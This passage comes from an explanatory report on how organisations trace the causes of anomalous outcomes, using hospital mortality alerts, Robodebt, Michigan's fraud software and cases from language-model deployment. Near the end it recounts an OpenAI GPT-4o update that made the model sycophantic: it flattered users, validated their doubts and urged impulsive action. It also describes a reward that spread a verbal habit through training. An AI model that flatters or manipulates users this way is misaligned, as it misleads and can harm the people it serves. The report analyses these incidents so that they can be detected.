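The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to train a model on a combination of health and costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used recorded data, and the researchers described putting the improvements into use as a goal.

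In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software as Impact Pro, to show that it wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost". They had, but they objected to using cost as a measure of need.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) later reduced the problem in another way, in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Using an artificial version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, they kept future costs as the target but removed past costs, age, sex and race from the inputs. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Past costs help to predict future costs, but they also reflect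 past differences in access to care. Better results from changing the inputs therefore don't show that the target was sound.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that could identify the biased cost target from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. An organisation may therefore be able to test its choice of target before training a full model.

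A US federal rule from 2024 prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Health organisations had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that shifting priorities and a reorganisation at the health department had made future enforcement less clear.

None of the retraining results show whether changing the target makes patients healthier. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, and the retrained models rely on much the same assumption. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, Obermeyer (2025) told Congress that existing data are enough to check an AI tool's predictions, but that measuring its effect on patients' health requires a randomised trial.

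### Reweighting logged decisions

If a system makes some decisions partly at random, its logs already contain small experiments. An analyst can use them to estimate the outcomes another policy would have produced, by giving more weight to the decisions that policy would have made more often.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agency stopped claim $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that it would do so under the alternative policy. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if staff reversed the stop and 0 if they upheld it. The inverse-propensity estimate of the number of reversals under the alternative is

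$$\hat R=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{stopped}}\frac{q_i}{p_i}\,Y_i.$$

Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for similar claims that the agency happened not to stop. If staff would reverse a stop on claim $i$, the claim appears in the sum with probability $p_i$ and adds $q_i/p_i$ when it does, so on average it adds the correct amount, $q_i$.

Suppose the agency fills its last 500 places by lottery from 1,000 claims near the cut-off, and self-employed people have a higher chance of being stopped than employees. The agency wants to know what would happen if it gave employees the higher chance instead.

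| | Claims | Chance of a stop | Stopped | Reversed | Chance under the alternative | Weight | Estimated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 400 | 80% | 320 | 96 | 20% | 0.25 | 24 |
| Employees | 600 | 30% | 180 | 9 | 70% | 2.33 | 21 |
| All | 1,000 | | 500 | 105 | | | 45 |

The alternative would also stop 500 claims, but staff would reverse about 45 of them instead of 105. Unlike the replay, this estimate is based entirely on actual reviews, but it is sensitive to chance because the figure for employees comes from only nine people. If staff had reversed 12 of those stops instead of nine, the estimate would have risen from 21 to 28. The smaller the original chance of a stop, the more each reversal counts and the less stable the estimate.

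The method fails for a fixed rule. The agency's actual software always stops the 5,000 highest-ranked claims, so $p_i$ is always 1 or 0. The 800 claims that only the old weight would have stopped have $p_i=0$, so they never appear in the sum, and their weight would be 1/0 if they did. On the June log, the formula gives 440 reversals for the old weight, as if staff would have upheld all 800 of those stops. Raji and colleagues point out that automated decision systems usually have this problem, because their scores are a fixed function of the inputs.

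When staff make the decisions, the probabilities usually lie between 0 and 1, but the analyst has to estimate them from the records. If staff acted on information that nobody recorded, the weights will be wrong. A lottery avoids this problem if the agency stores each claim's probability with the decision.

### Withdrawing the suspected part

The agency can also restore the old weight and observe the results. This test includes what a replay omits, such as how claimants and reviewers respond. The agency must be able to reverse the change without altering anything else, and it must then wait up to 90 days for the reviews.

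Suppose it restores the old weight for the September stops, and staff reverse 540. That is within the ordinary limit of 564, so the alert ends. This return to normal is only weak evidence that the heavier weight was the cause or that the problem is over.

Agencies usually make repairs after an unusually bad month, and the months that follow tend to be better anyway. A temporary cause may also have ended. If late tax returns had raised the number of reversals in June, most of those returns could have arrived by September. Staff also often repair several things at once. The bank that restored the previous version of its whole system stopped the failures but still had to find the faulty component.

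Even if the repair did lower the total, another fault may remain. According to the table of four counts, restoring the old feed instead would have reduced reversals to 520, which is also within the limit, so whichever team goes first will see its repair succeed. If the agency restores the old weight but keeps the late feed, reversals will return to 700 the next time someone raises the weight.

The total can also look normal because something else has changed. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. Researchers found that this share appeared stable while the algorithm that identifies high-risk veterans wrongly included more people, according to an account published by HMP Global Learning Network. At the benefits agency, stricter reviewers or a confusing new letter that discouraged claimants from replying would reduce reversals,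 even if the number of wrongful stops stayed the same.

Making a prediction before the repair gives a better test. The replay predicts about 540 reversals and shows which claims should leave the list. If reversals fall mainly among stops of that kind, the explanation is more convincing. If staff also reverse fewer of the 4,200 stops that both weights would make, something besides the weight has changed.

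### Random assignment

In a randomised withdrawal, the agency removes the suspected part for some randomly chosen cases and keeps it for the rest. Other changes during the test affect both groups alike. This differs from a holdout group, where the agency doesn't act on the system's decision at all.

The agency could score a random half of its claims with the old weight and the other half with the heavier one. Each half needs its own quota of 2,500 stops. With a shared quota, the heavier weight would push claims from its half into the top 5,000 and displace claims from the other half, so the comparison would exaggerate the weight's effect. The reviewers shouldn't know which weight applied to a claim, because they might treat the two groups differently.

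If the earlier estimate is right, staff will reverse 270 stops in the half with the old weight and 350 in the other. The difference of 80 is 3.4 standard deviations. Comparing one month before the withdrawal with one month after would show a larger difference, 160, but that is only 2.1 standard deviations because the total varies so much from month to month. That variation mostly cancels when both halves run in the same month.

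Some parts can't run for only half of the claims, so the agency could instead choose at random which months to use them, but this takes much longer. Even with six months on and six off, the difference in average monthly reversals would have a standard deviation of about 31. If the suspected part is guidance to reviewers, the agency could randomise by local office, although there are fewer offices than claims and they differ more from one another.

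Randomised withdrawal leaves half of the claimants exposed to a part that the agency already suspects. In this example, about 80 more of them would have their payments wrongly stopped in a month. If the replay and the audit already provide strong evidence, the agency should probably withdraw the heavier weight for everyone and accept weaker proof.

The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. With the new feed running, the trial would show that the heavier weight adds 160 reversals a month, but with the old feed the weight would add only 20. To measure both effects, the agency could divide the claims into four groups, one for each combination of weight and feed, with 1,250 stops each. The expected reversals are 125 with neither change, 130 with only the heavier weight, 135 with only the new feed, and 175 with both. The part of the increase that needs both changes is 175 − 135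 − 130 + 125 = 35, with a standard deviation of about 22, so one month isn't enough to establish it. After four months it would be 140, with a standard deviation of about 45.

Random assignment measures an average effect, so it can't show why the agency stopped claim 48213. To find out, staff can replay that claim with the payroll data filled in. They don't need any missing outcomes, because they are testing only what the software would have done.

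## How an alert becomes an inquiry

None of these tests will happen unless somebody has the job of responding to the alert. The best evidence on what happens after an alert comes from English hospitals. In 2007, researchers at Imperial College London began writing to hospitals with unexpectedly high numbers of patient deaths. The letters concerned care by doctors and nurses, not automated decisions, but the hospitals, like the benefits agency, had a surprising total with no obvious cause.

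In the first eight months, Stafford Hospital had six alerts for different conditions and procedures. The alerts helped trigger an inspection that found "appalling" failures in emergency care, and a public inquiry followed (Aylin, Bottle and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts*).

### From death rates to case notes

The system worked like this:

1. Each month, the researchers updated a cumulative sum chart for each of 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 NHS trusts, which are organisations that run one or more hospitals. They set the limits so that a chart had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year.
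2. They screened the alerts by hand. They held back those with fewer than five expected deaths and those that repeated a recent alert, as well as some for procedures that hospitals said they recorded unreliably.
3. They sent the trust's chief executive a letter with the chart and the figures for the past 12 months. It listed chance, poor data and unusual patients among the possible reasons and drew no conclusion.
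4. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English hospitals, received a copy of every alert, including those held back. Its analysts decided whether to ask the trust to investigate.
5. The trust investigated, usually by having staff read the case notes of some of the patients.
6. A CQC panel of clinicians and analysts read the reply and either closed the case or asked for more.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is strict for one chart, but there were more than 16,000. The researchers could expect up to 17 false alarms a year, or 49 over three years. They had 255 alerts in roughly that time, so chance may have produced 19% of them.

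In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. The researchers sent 654 of these to trusts. They also reviewed the CQC's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013, of which the CQC had pursued 154. For 127 of the 204, the files contained no reason for pursuing or dropping the alert, so nobody can check whether the CQC dropped the right ones.

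The table shows what the trusts reported about the 154 alerts. Coding means recording diagnoses and treatments in the hospital's database. The statistical model uses these records to calculate the expected number of deaths.

| Finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 51 | 33% |
| Both care and coding | 55 | 36% |
| Coding only | 22 | 14% |
| Nothing to improve | 17 | 11% |
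| Unusual patients only | 3 | 2% |
| No review, or no cause given | 6 | 4% |

Trusts found care that needed improvement in 69% of the investigations and coding problems in 50%. In 38 cases (25%), they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

The process was slow and took a lot of work. A letter went out a median of 15 weeks after the chart crossed its limit, and the CQC typically took another 23 weeks to close the case. Hospital staff read 3,856 sets of case notes, or about 100 for each of the 38 alerts where failings might have mattered.

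### The missing comparison group

A finding of poor care in 69% of investigations sounds like a good record for the alerts. But Cecil and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts, and reviewers who look for faults will find some almost anywhere. Earlier research that they cite judged about 5% of all hospital deaths potentially avoidable and found such deaths in every hospital it sampled. The typical review after an alert covered 24 patients. If all 24 had died in a hospital with that average rate, the chance that at least one death was potentially avoidable would be

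$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 71\%.$$

The trusts reported possible harm much less often than this, perhaps because some of the 24 had survived or because trusts are lenient when they judge themselves. The calculation still shows that a high share of reviews with findings doesn't prove that anything unusual happened.

The reviewers also knew there had been an alert. Cecil and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, and reviewers who know that a patient died are prone to outcome bias as well.

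Trusts with repeated alerts for the same condition reported deficiencies in care in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for single alerts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that alerts detect bad care, because trusts with repeated alerts should have had the most persistent problems. There were only 27 repeated cases, however, so the difference may be due to chance. Marang-van de Mheen, Abel and Shojania (2018), in *Mortality alerts, actions taken and declining mortality*, suggest that a death rate only slightly above the expected one can set off several alerts if it lasts long enough, even without a real deficiency in care.

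Case notes are an imperfect standard. Reviewers agree only moderately on which deaths were avoidable, according to Aylin and colleagues. They also describe a study of heart attacks in which patients who waited more than 45 minutes for clot-dissolving drugs had 37% higher odds of dying than those who waited 30 minutes or less. Some of the patients who died would have lived with faster treatment, but a reviewer can rarely tell which ones. The effect of the delay is visible in the total number of deaths but in hardly any single file, like the effect of a faulty weight at the benefits agency.

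In a fairer test, independent reviewers would read notes from hospitals with and without alerts but not know which were which. Aylin and colleagues list a blinded review among the work still to be done.

### Deaths after an alert

If alerts lead to better care, fewer patients should die afterwards. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) followed death rates for 172 alerts at 93 trusts, from a year before each alert to almost two years after it. Using a model, they estimated that the risk of death, adjusted for the mix of patients, fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. It was back to the expected level within 18 months.

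The monthly averages behind the model show when the fall happened. Each figure is for one condition or procedure at one trust.

| Period | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three months up to the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Months 1–3 after it | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 4–6 | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| Months 7–9 | 2.37 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| Months 10–12 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

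About four fifths of the fall came in the first three months. The quickest letter took 13 weeks, so most of the improvement happened before any trust had heard from Imperial College.

The ratio fell by 40% in these averages, compared with 61% in the model. The model's figure is probably larger because it compares the later death rate with what the rate would have been if the earlier rise of 5% a month had continued. With no delay, the same model gives a fall of 38%. Extending the earlier rise by nine months would increase that to 60%.

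### Regression to the mean

The most likely explanation for much of the early fall is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and that luck seldom lasts, so the next result tends to be closer to the average.

The benefits agency's 100 local offices are an example of how large the effect can be. Even if nothing is wrong at any of them, about six will have nine or more reversals in a given month. Those six will average 9.7 reversals that month and five the next, the same as the other offices. If head office sends each of the six a stern letter, it will see their reversals drop by almost half and may conclude that the letters caused the drop.

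Alerts caused purely by chance can't explain the whole fall in hospital deaths. If a fifth of the alerts were due to chance and only those trusts returned to normal, the ratio would have fallen only from 1.89 to about 1.72. But chance also exaggerates real problems, because a chart is most likely to cross its limit when a real problem and a bad month coincide. Cecil and colleagues add that the estimate of a fifth may be too low, since it assumes the same underlying death rate everywhere.

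The research paper suggests that the fall could be due to regression to the mean, or to hospitals watching their own figures and acting before the letter came. Visits to some of the hospitals supported the second explanation. The plain-English summary by Aylin and colleagues makes a stronger claim, that the fall suggests trusts "often take action before they are notified". The evidence supports only the research paper's more cautious interpretation.

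Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues doubt that hospitals could have improved so fast. They ask why a hospital that knew about a serious problem would have waited until it was bad enough to set off an alert, and they find it unclear how a hospital could reduce deaths after heart bypass surgery in under nine months. For sepsis, the most common reason for an alert, hospitals can recognise more of the mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases without preventing any deaths. Cecil and colleagues checked for changes in coding after heart attack and sepsis alerts and found them too small to explain the fall, although Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues consider hospital databases a poor source of data on sepsis.

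A comparison group would have helped here too. Aylin's protocol for the project, which has the same title as the final report, proposed using trusts without alerts as the comparison group. The published study dropped this because alerts happen at different times, so there is no single date from which to follow the other trusts. Comparing trusts just above the limit with trusts just below it might avoid this problem, since both groups would have had similar bad luck but only one would have received letters.

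### Which questions come first

Investigators have good reasons to start an inquiry with the data. The health researcher Richard Lilford and colleagues arranged the causes of unusual results as a pyramid, which *The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* applies to cardiac arrests. The levels are ordered by how much variation they are thought to cause, from the most at the base (the data) to the least at the top (individual practitioners). Here are the five levels, with questions that a hospital and the benefits agency might ask.

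| Level | Hospital | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Did clerks start recording diagnoses differently? | Did staff count or link reversals differently? |
| Case mix | Were the patients sicker than the model assumed? | Did different people claim, or did the software select different people? |
| Structure | Were there enough nurses and beds? | Were there enough reviewers for the quota? |
| Process | Did patients get antibiotics on time? | Which rules, versions or feeds changed? |
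| Individuals | Did one surgeon have unusual results? | Did one reviewer reverse far more stops than the others? |

The lower questions are also cheaper. An analyst can often answer them at a desk, without accusing anyone.

Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, show how much such a desk exercise can achieve. The ratio is the number of deaths divided by the expected number, times 100. At a trust in Shropshire it rose from 99 to 118 in a year, which marked the trust as having high mortality. Of the trust's two hospitals, the one in Telford had the larger increase, from 105 to 130.

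They then looked at actual and expected deaths separately. Actual deaths had hardly changed at either hospital, but expected deaths had fallen, especially in Telford. Either the patients had become healthier but were dying anyway, which would suggest worse care, or they only looked healthier in the database. Their average age and the share of emergencies were about the same as before, and they were staying longer, although healthier patients would be expected to leave sooner. But the hospital was recording fewer additional diagnoses per patient, which lowered the number of deaths predicted by the model. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that coding accounted for part of the rise in the ratio, but that it was hard to say how much.

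The benefits agency can do the same when its baseline comes from the model's scores. If reversals exceed the expected number, staff should first check whether the number of reversals or the expected number has changed.

A harmless explanation for an alert doesn't show that everything else is fine. The trust's own review of case notes had found no significant concerns by the time Mohammed and Stevens wrote. In 2022, an independent review led by the midwife Donna Ockenden found that the same trust had failed mothers and babies for two decades, and that 201 babies could have survived with better care. The coding explanation may still be correct, because these deaths would barely affect a ratio that covers a whole hospital.

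Starting with the data can also let a hospital put off examining its care indefinitely. The public inquiry into Stafford criticised managers for attributing the high death rate to coding. Half of the investigations in the CQC's files found coding problems, so almost any hospital that wants such an explanation has a fair chance of finding one. A deadline for each level would limit the delay. If people may be coming to harm, investigators should examine the process while the analysts are still checking the data.

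### Should an alert count as a verdict?

Hospital statisticians have argued for years about how strongly a high death rate indicates poor care. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) calls the practice "a bad idea that just won't go away". Aylin and colleagues reply that most such criticism concerns a single ratio for a whole hospital, while their alerts concern specific conditions. They also question a much-cited review that linked better care to lower mortality in only 26 of 51 comparisons, arguing that many of its studies were too small to detect a link.

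Aylin and colleagues support using death rates by citing an official review of 14 trusts with high mortality in 2013, after which 11 went into special measures, a regime for failing hospitals. The inspectors didn't visit 14 trusts with ordinary mortality for comparison, so nobody knows how many of those would also have gone into special measures. Aylin and colleagues themselves call this evidence anecdotal.

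Another way to test the alerts is to see whether they coincide with other signs of trouble. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, in *What is the relationship between mortality alerts and other indicators of quality*, compared trusts with and without alerts between 2011 and 2013. Trusts with an alert had bed occupancy 2.2 percentage points higher, fewer nurses per bed and slightly less satisfied patients. They were in deficit in 26% of cases, compared with 13% for trusts that had never had an alert. Their overall hospital mortality was also higher, but this is weak support because it includes the deaths that set off the alerts.

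About the same share of patients in both groups suffered harms such as falls and pressure ulcers. Hospitals report these harms themselves, so a badly run hospital may miss more of them. The study had too few heart attack alerts to test its only measure of treatment, how quickly patients had a blocked artery opened. On the whole, the study supports using alerts to decide where to look, but the differences are far too small to judge any one trust by its alerts.

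The regulator seems to have taken a similar view. CQC explains in *Regulator publishes closed mortality outlier alerts for the first time* that it publishes only closed cases, after finding out why the alert occurred. The Health Foundation, a British charity, has published a comparison of such alerts with the early warning scores that nurses use. A high score means that someone should examine the patient, but a nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score will still call for help.

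How an organisation treats alerts also affects the data it gets. If the benefits agency treats an alert as a verdict, its reviewers have a reason to uphold doubtful stops. The reversal rate will then look better even though the decisions are getting worse.

### A faster system for maternity units

From 2009 to 2020, the CQC ran its own programme for following up unusual death rates, according to its evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry into a nurse's murder of babies at a hospital in Chester. A newer system for maternity care works much faster. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced the system's introduction in every maternity service in the country.

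The Maternity Outcomes Signal System tracks events that are more likely to result from poor care, according to NHS England's *Annex 5*, such as stillbirths and newborn deaths at full term. After a signal, the unit's leaders must complete a safety check within eight working days and share the result with regional officials. The form asks whether any of the events were unavoidable, but NHS England (2025) tells staff to carry out the check even if they were. A unit therefore cannot end the inquiry by explaining away the cases one at a time.

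Faster alerts bring more false alarms. NHS England describes an amber signal as 95% confidence that the increase is real, and a red one as 99%. If this means that a unit with no problem has a 5% chance of an amber signal, far fewer than 95% of the signals may be real. Suppose that 10 of 100 units have a problem and half of those produce a signal. There would then be five real signals, and the other 90 units would produce four or five false ones. At that rate, it is reasonable to respond to each signal with a quick check of safety procedures, but not with a nine-month investigation.

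### What carries over to automated decisions

Any organisation could copy these features of the hospital system. The people who calculated the alerts didn't run the hospitals. Each letter went to a named person, a regulator got a copy, and somebody had to reply. The benefits agency could send its alerts to an official outside the team that maintains the software and set a deadline for that team to answer.

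Software leaves a better record than a hospital ward, and staff can replay its decisions, so an inquiry into software should usually reveal more than a reading of case notes. But hospitals are useful to compare with one another because their staff and habits differ, while an agency's offices all run the same software. Hospitals also learn about nearly every death on their wards, whereas an agency that relies on appeals sees only some of its errors.

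### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), based on the claimants' allegations. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software could determine that they had committed fraud without any staff reviewing the case. It also spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, so someone who worked for part of a quarter and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden income. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute.

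Appeals were a poor warning because claimants had 30 days to object, and many learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. A low number of appeals could therefore mean that few people knew they had anything to appeal. The agency's revenue did change, rising from about $3 million to more than $69 million, according to the allegations in the court's opinion. But an agency that expects new software to catch more fraud will probably take such an increase as a sign of success.

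The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued it in federal court. It then reviewed its past findings, and by August 2017 it had the results for 62,784 of them:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer and staff together | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and 44% is still far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. The agency could have discovered the problem within months by re-examining a random 100 of the computer's findings in early 2014. About 85 would have been wrong, with a margin of error of seven. Nobody was required to review the results as a whole, and each successful appeal corrected only one person's record.

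### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar calculation to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone couldn't supply old payslips, the department divided the annual figure evenly over the year.

For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and the department sends her a debt notice.

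The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, set out how many warnings officials had received.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law | The scheme went ahead without a change in the law |
| Early 2017 | Complaints flooded in, and about one in five people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing | The department changed its letters and procedures but kept averaging |
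| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average didn't prove a debt | The department didn't appeal, and it went on averaging other people's income |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found the method unlawful | Officials left the advice in draft |

The department stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared one woman's debt invalid. When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

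The department had the aggregate figure of one in five within months of the scheme's full launch. But the government treated these people as having cleared up a discrepancy, as the letters had asked them to do, so the figure in effect became part of the baseline.

The complaints led to an outside investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 and mostly recommended clearer letters and better support. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, which gave officials a reason not to ask whether the method was lawful.

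Carney's ruling is an exception to the rule that little can be learned from a single outcome. His reasoning applied to every debt based on an average, so one official who read the decision and asked how many others it covered could have started an inquiry in March 2017, 32 months before the department stopped raising such debts. Tribunal decisions at that level were not public, and because the department didn't appeal, no higher body had to consider the question. An agency that records only whether a decision was reversed will miss a ruling like this. It also needs to record the reason, and to send any reversal that rejects the method straight to the people who can stop using it.

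## Tracing patterns in the output of language models and AI agents

Robodebt's averaging was a written rule that officials could find and stop using, but patterns in a language model's output usually don't come from such a rule. The model produces text using billions of numerical settings adjusted by training, and nobody chose any of them to create a particular pattern. The cause may be the training, the standing instructions that the company puts before each conversation, or the software that runs the model. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, the cause may also be a mistake it made much earlier in the task.

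Outcomes are also harder to find. The benefits agency can count reversals, but nobody reverses a slightly odd chatbot answer, so companies mostly have to rely on complaints, ratings and their own tests.

### The goblin inquiry

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company did not find this especially alarming, but staff looked again after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

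This time they noticed a difference between the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, which had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many mentions as other answers. This was only a correlation. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the instructions alone could explain some of the whimsy. But it gave staff a reason to examine how they had trained that personality.

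In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring method called a reward rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. This was also a correlation, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised the score. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the word itself by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answers again. Not knowing that effect matters less here than it would elsewhere, because training reinforces whatever the highly rated answers contain.

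OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, so it did not explain why a third of the mentions came from other answers. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions. The rate without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with them, so the habit was not confined to the personality.

This step came closest to a test of any in the inquiry, because its result could have contradicted the idea that the habit was spreading. The result doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward was the source, since a second reward or new training data could have raised both rates. To rule that out, OpenAI would have had to train one version of the model with the reward and one without, and it reports no such comparison.

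OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop. Answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning can later serve as examples for fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. A rewarded word gets into the examples, and the next round of training makes it more common. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search supports the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the habit came from these examples.

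Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. The withdrawal tested the effect of the instructions, not of the reward. Total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds just from former Nerdy users getting ordinary answers, even if the habit had not changed anywhere else.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. After employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words. Unlike a faulty rule, which an agency can switch off the day it finds it, a faulty reward may already have affected the next model by the time anyone discovers it.

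### An update that tested well

The goblins did little harm, but a year earlier OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The benefits agency's heavier weight and late tax feed likewise looked harmless when each team tested only its own change.

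Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Its standard sets of test questions gave good results, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But people often like to hear that they are right, and the update had just added users' ratings to the training. The launch test therefore shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check.
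- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They had no figure to support this, and OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update finished rolling out on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Removing every change at once was the right way to stop the harm, but it couldn't show which change had caused it.

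*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI described the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. To separate the effects of three changes completely, the company would have to train and test eight versions of the model. OpenAI doesn't mention any such experiment in its account.

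### Three faults at once

In August 2025, users began to report that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the three faults in the serving software that caused the problem.

| Fault | Began | What happened | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
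| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next piece of text | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The faults affected different models and hardware at different rates, so the complaints had no common symptom and looked like random variation. The routing fault tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some people had a thoroughly bad session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

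Matching the complaints to changes made on the same day would have been misleading. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. That change increased the effect of a fault that was already 24 days old. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Reversing the change would have reduced the complaints but left all three faults in place. Overlapping faults also make a successful repair look like a failure. Someone who corrected the server settings on 2 September would have seen complaints continue because of the other two faults.

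The compiler bug was the hardest to find. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it had also hidden this bug. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so engineers would have learned little from replaying it once.

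Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. User complaints were the better signal, but in early August staff couldn't distinguish them from the usual dissatisfaction.

The findings kept changing until the end. On 12 September, the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing that staff had identified all the causes. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, and whether it affected that model remains uncertain, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

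In both the GPT-4o and the Claude case, people's impressions were right and the standard tests were wrong. Two such cases don't show that impressions are more reliable in general, because a company has little reason to publish a long account of complaints that turned out to be baseless. Both accounts also come from the companies themselves, and neither includes the data an outsider would need to check the explanation.

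### Pooling weak signals across tasks

A fault that appears in many places at a low rate may not trigger an alert in any of them. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), Kellogg, Ye and colleagues recommend capability-based monitoring to find such faults in hospitals, where one language model may do dozens of jobs. This means grouping jobs by the ability they rely on, such as summarising or translating, and monitoring each group as a whole.

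They also argue that the usual reason for monitoring a medical model doesn't apply to a general language model. A model trained to predict sepsis in one hospital's patients will get worse as the patients change. A general language model was never trained for that job or those patients, so it has no original population to drift away from. Its performance may still vary with the prompt, the length of the text, or supplier updates that the hospital may not know about.

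In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely for any one task to stand out. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and it can shorten the input for all three tasks.

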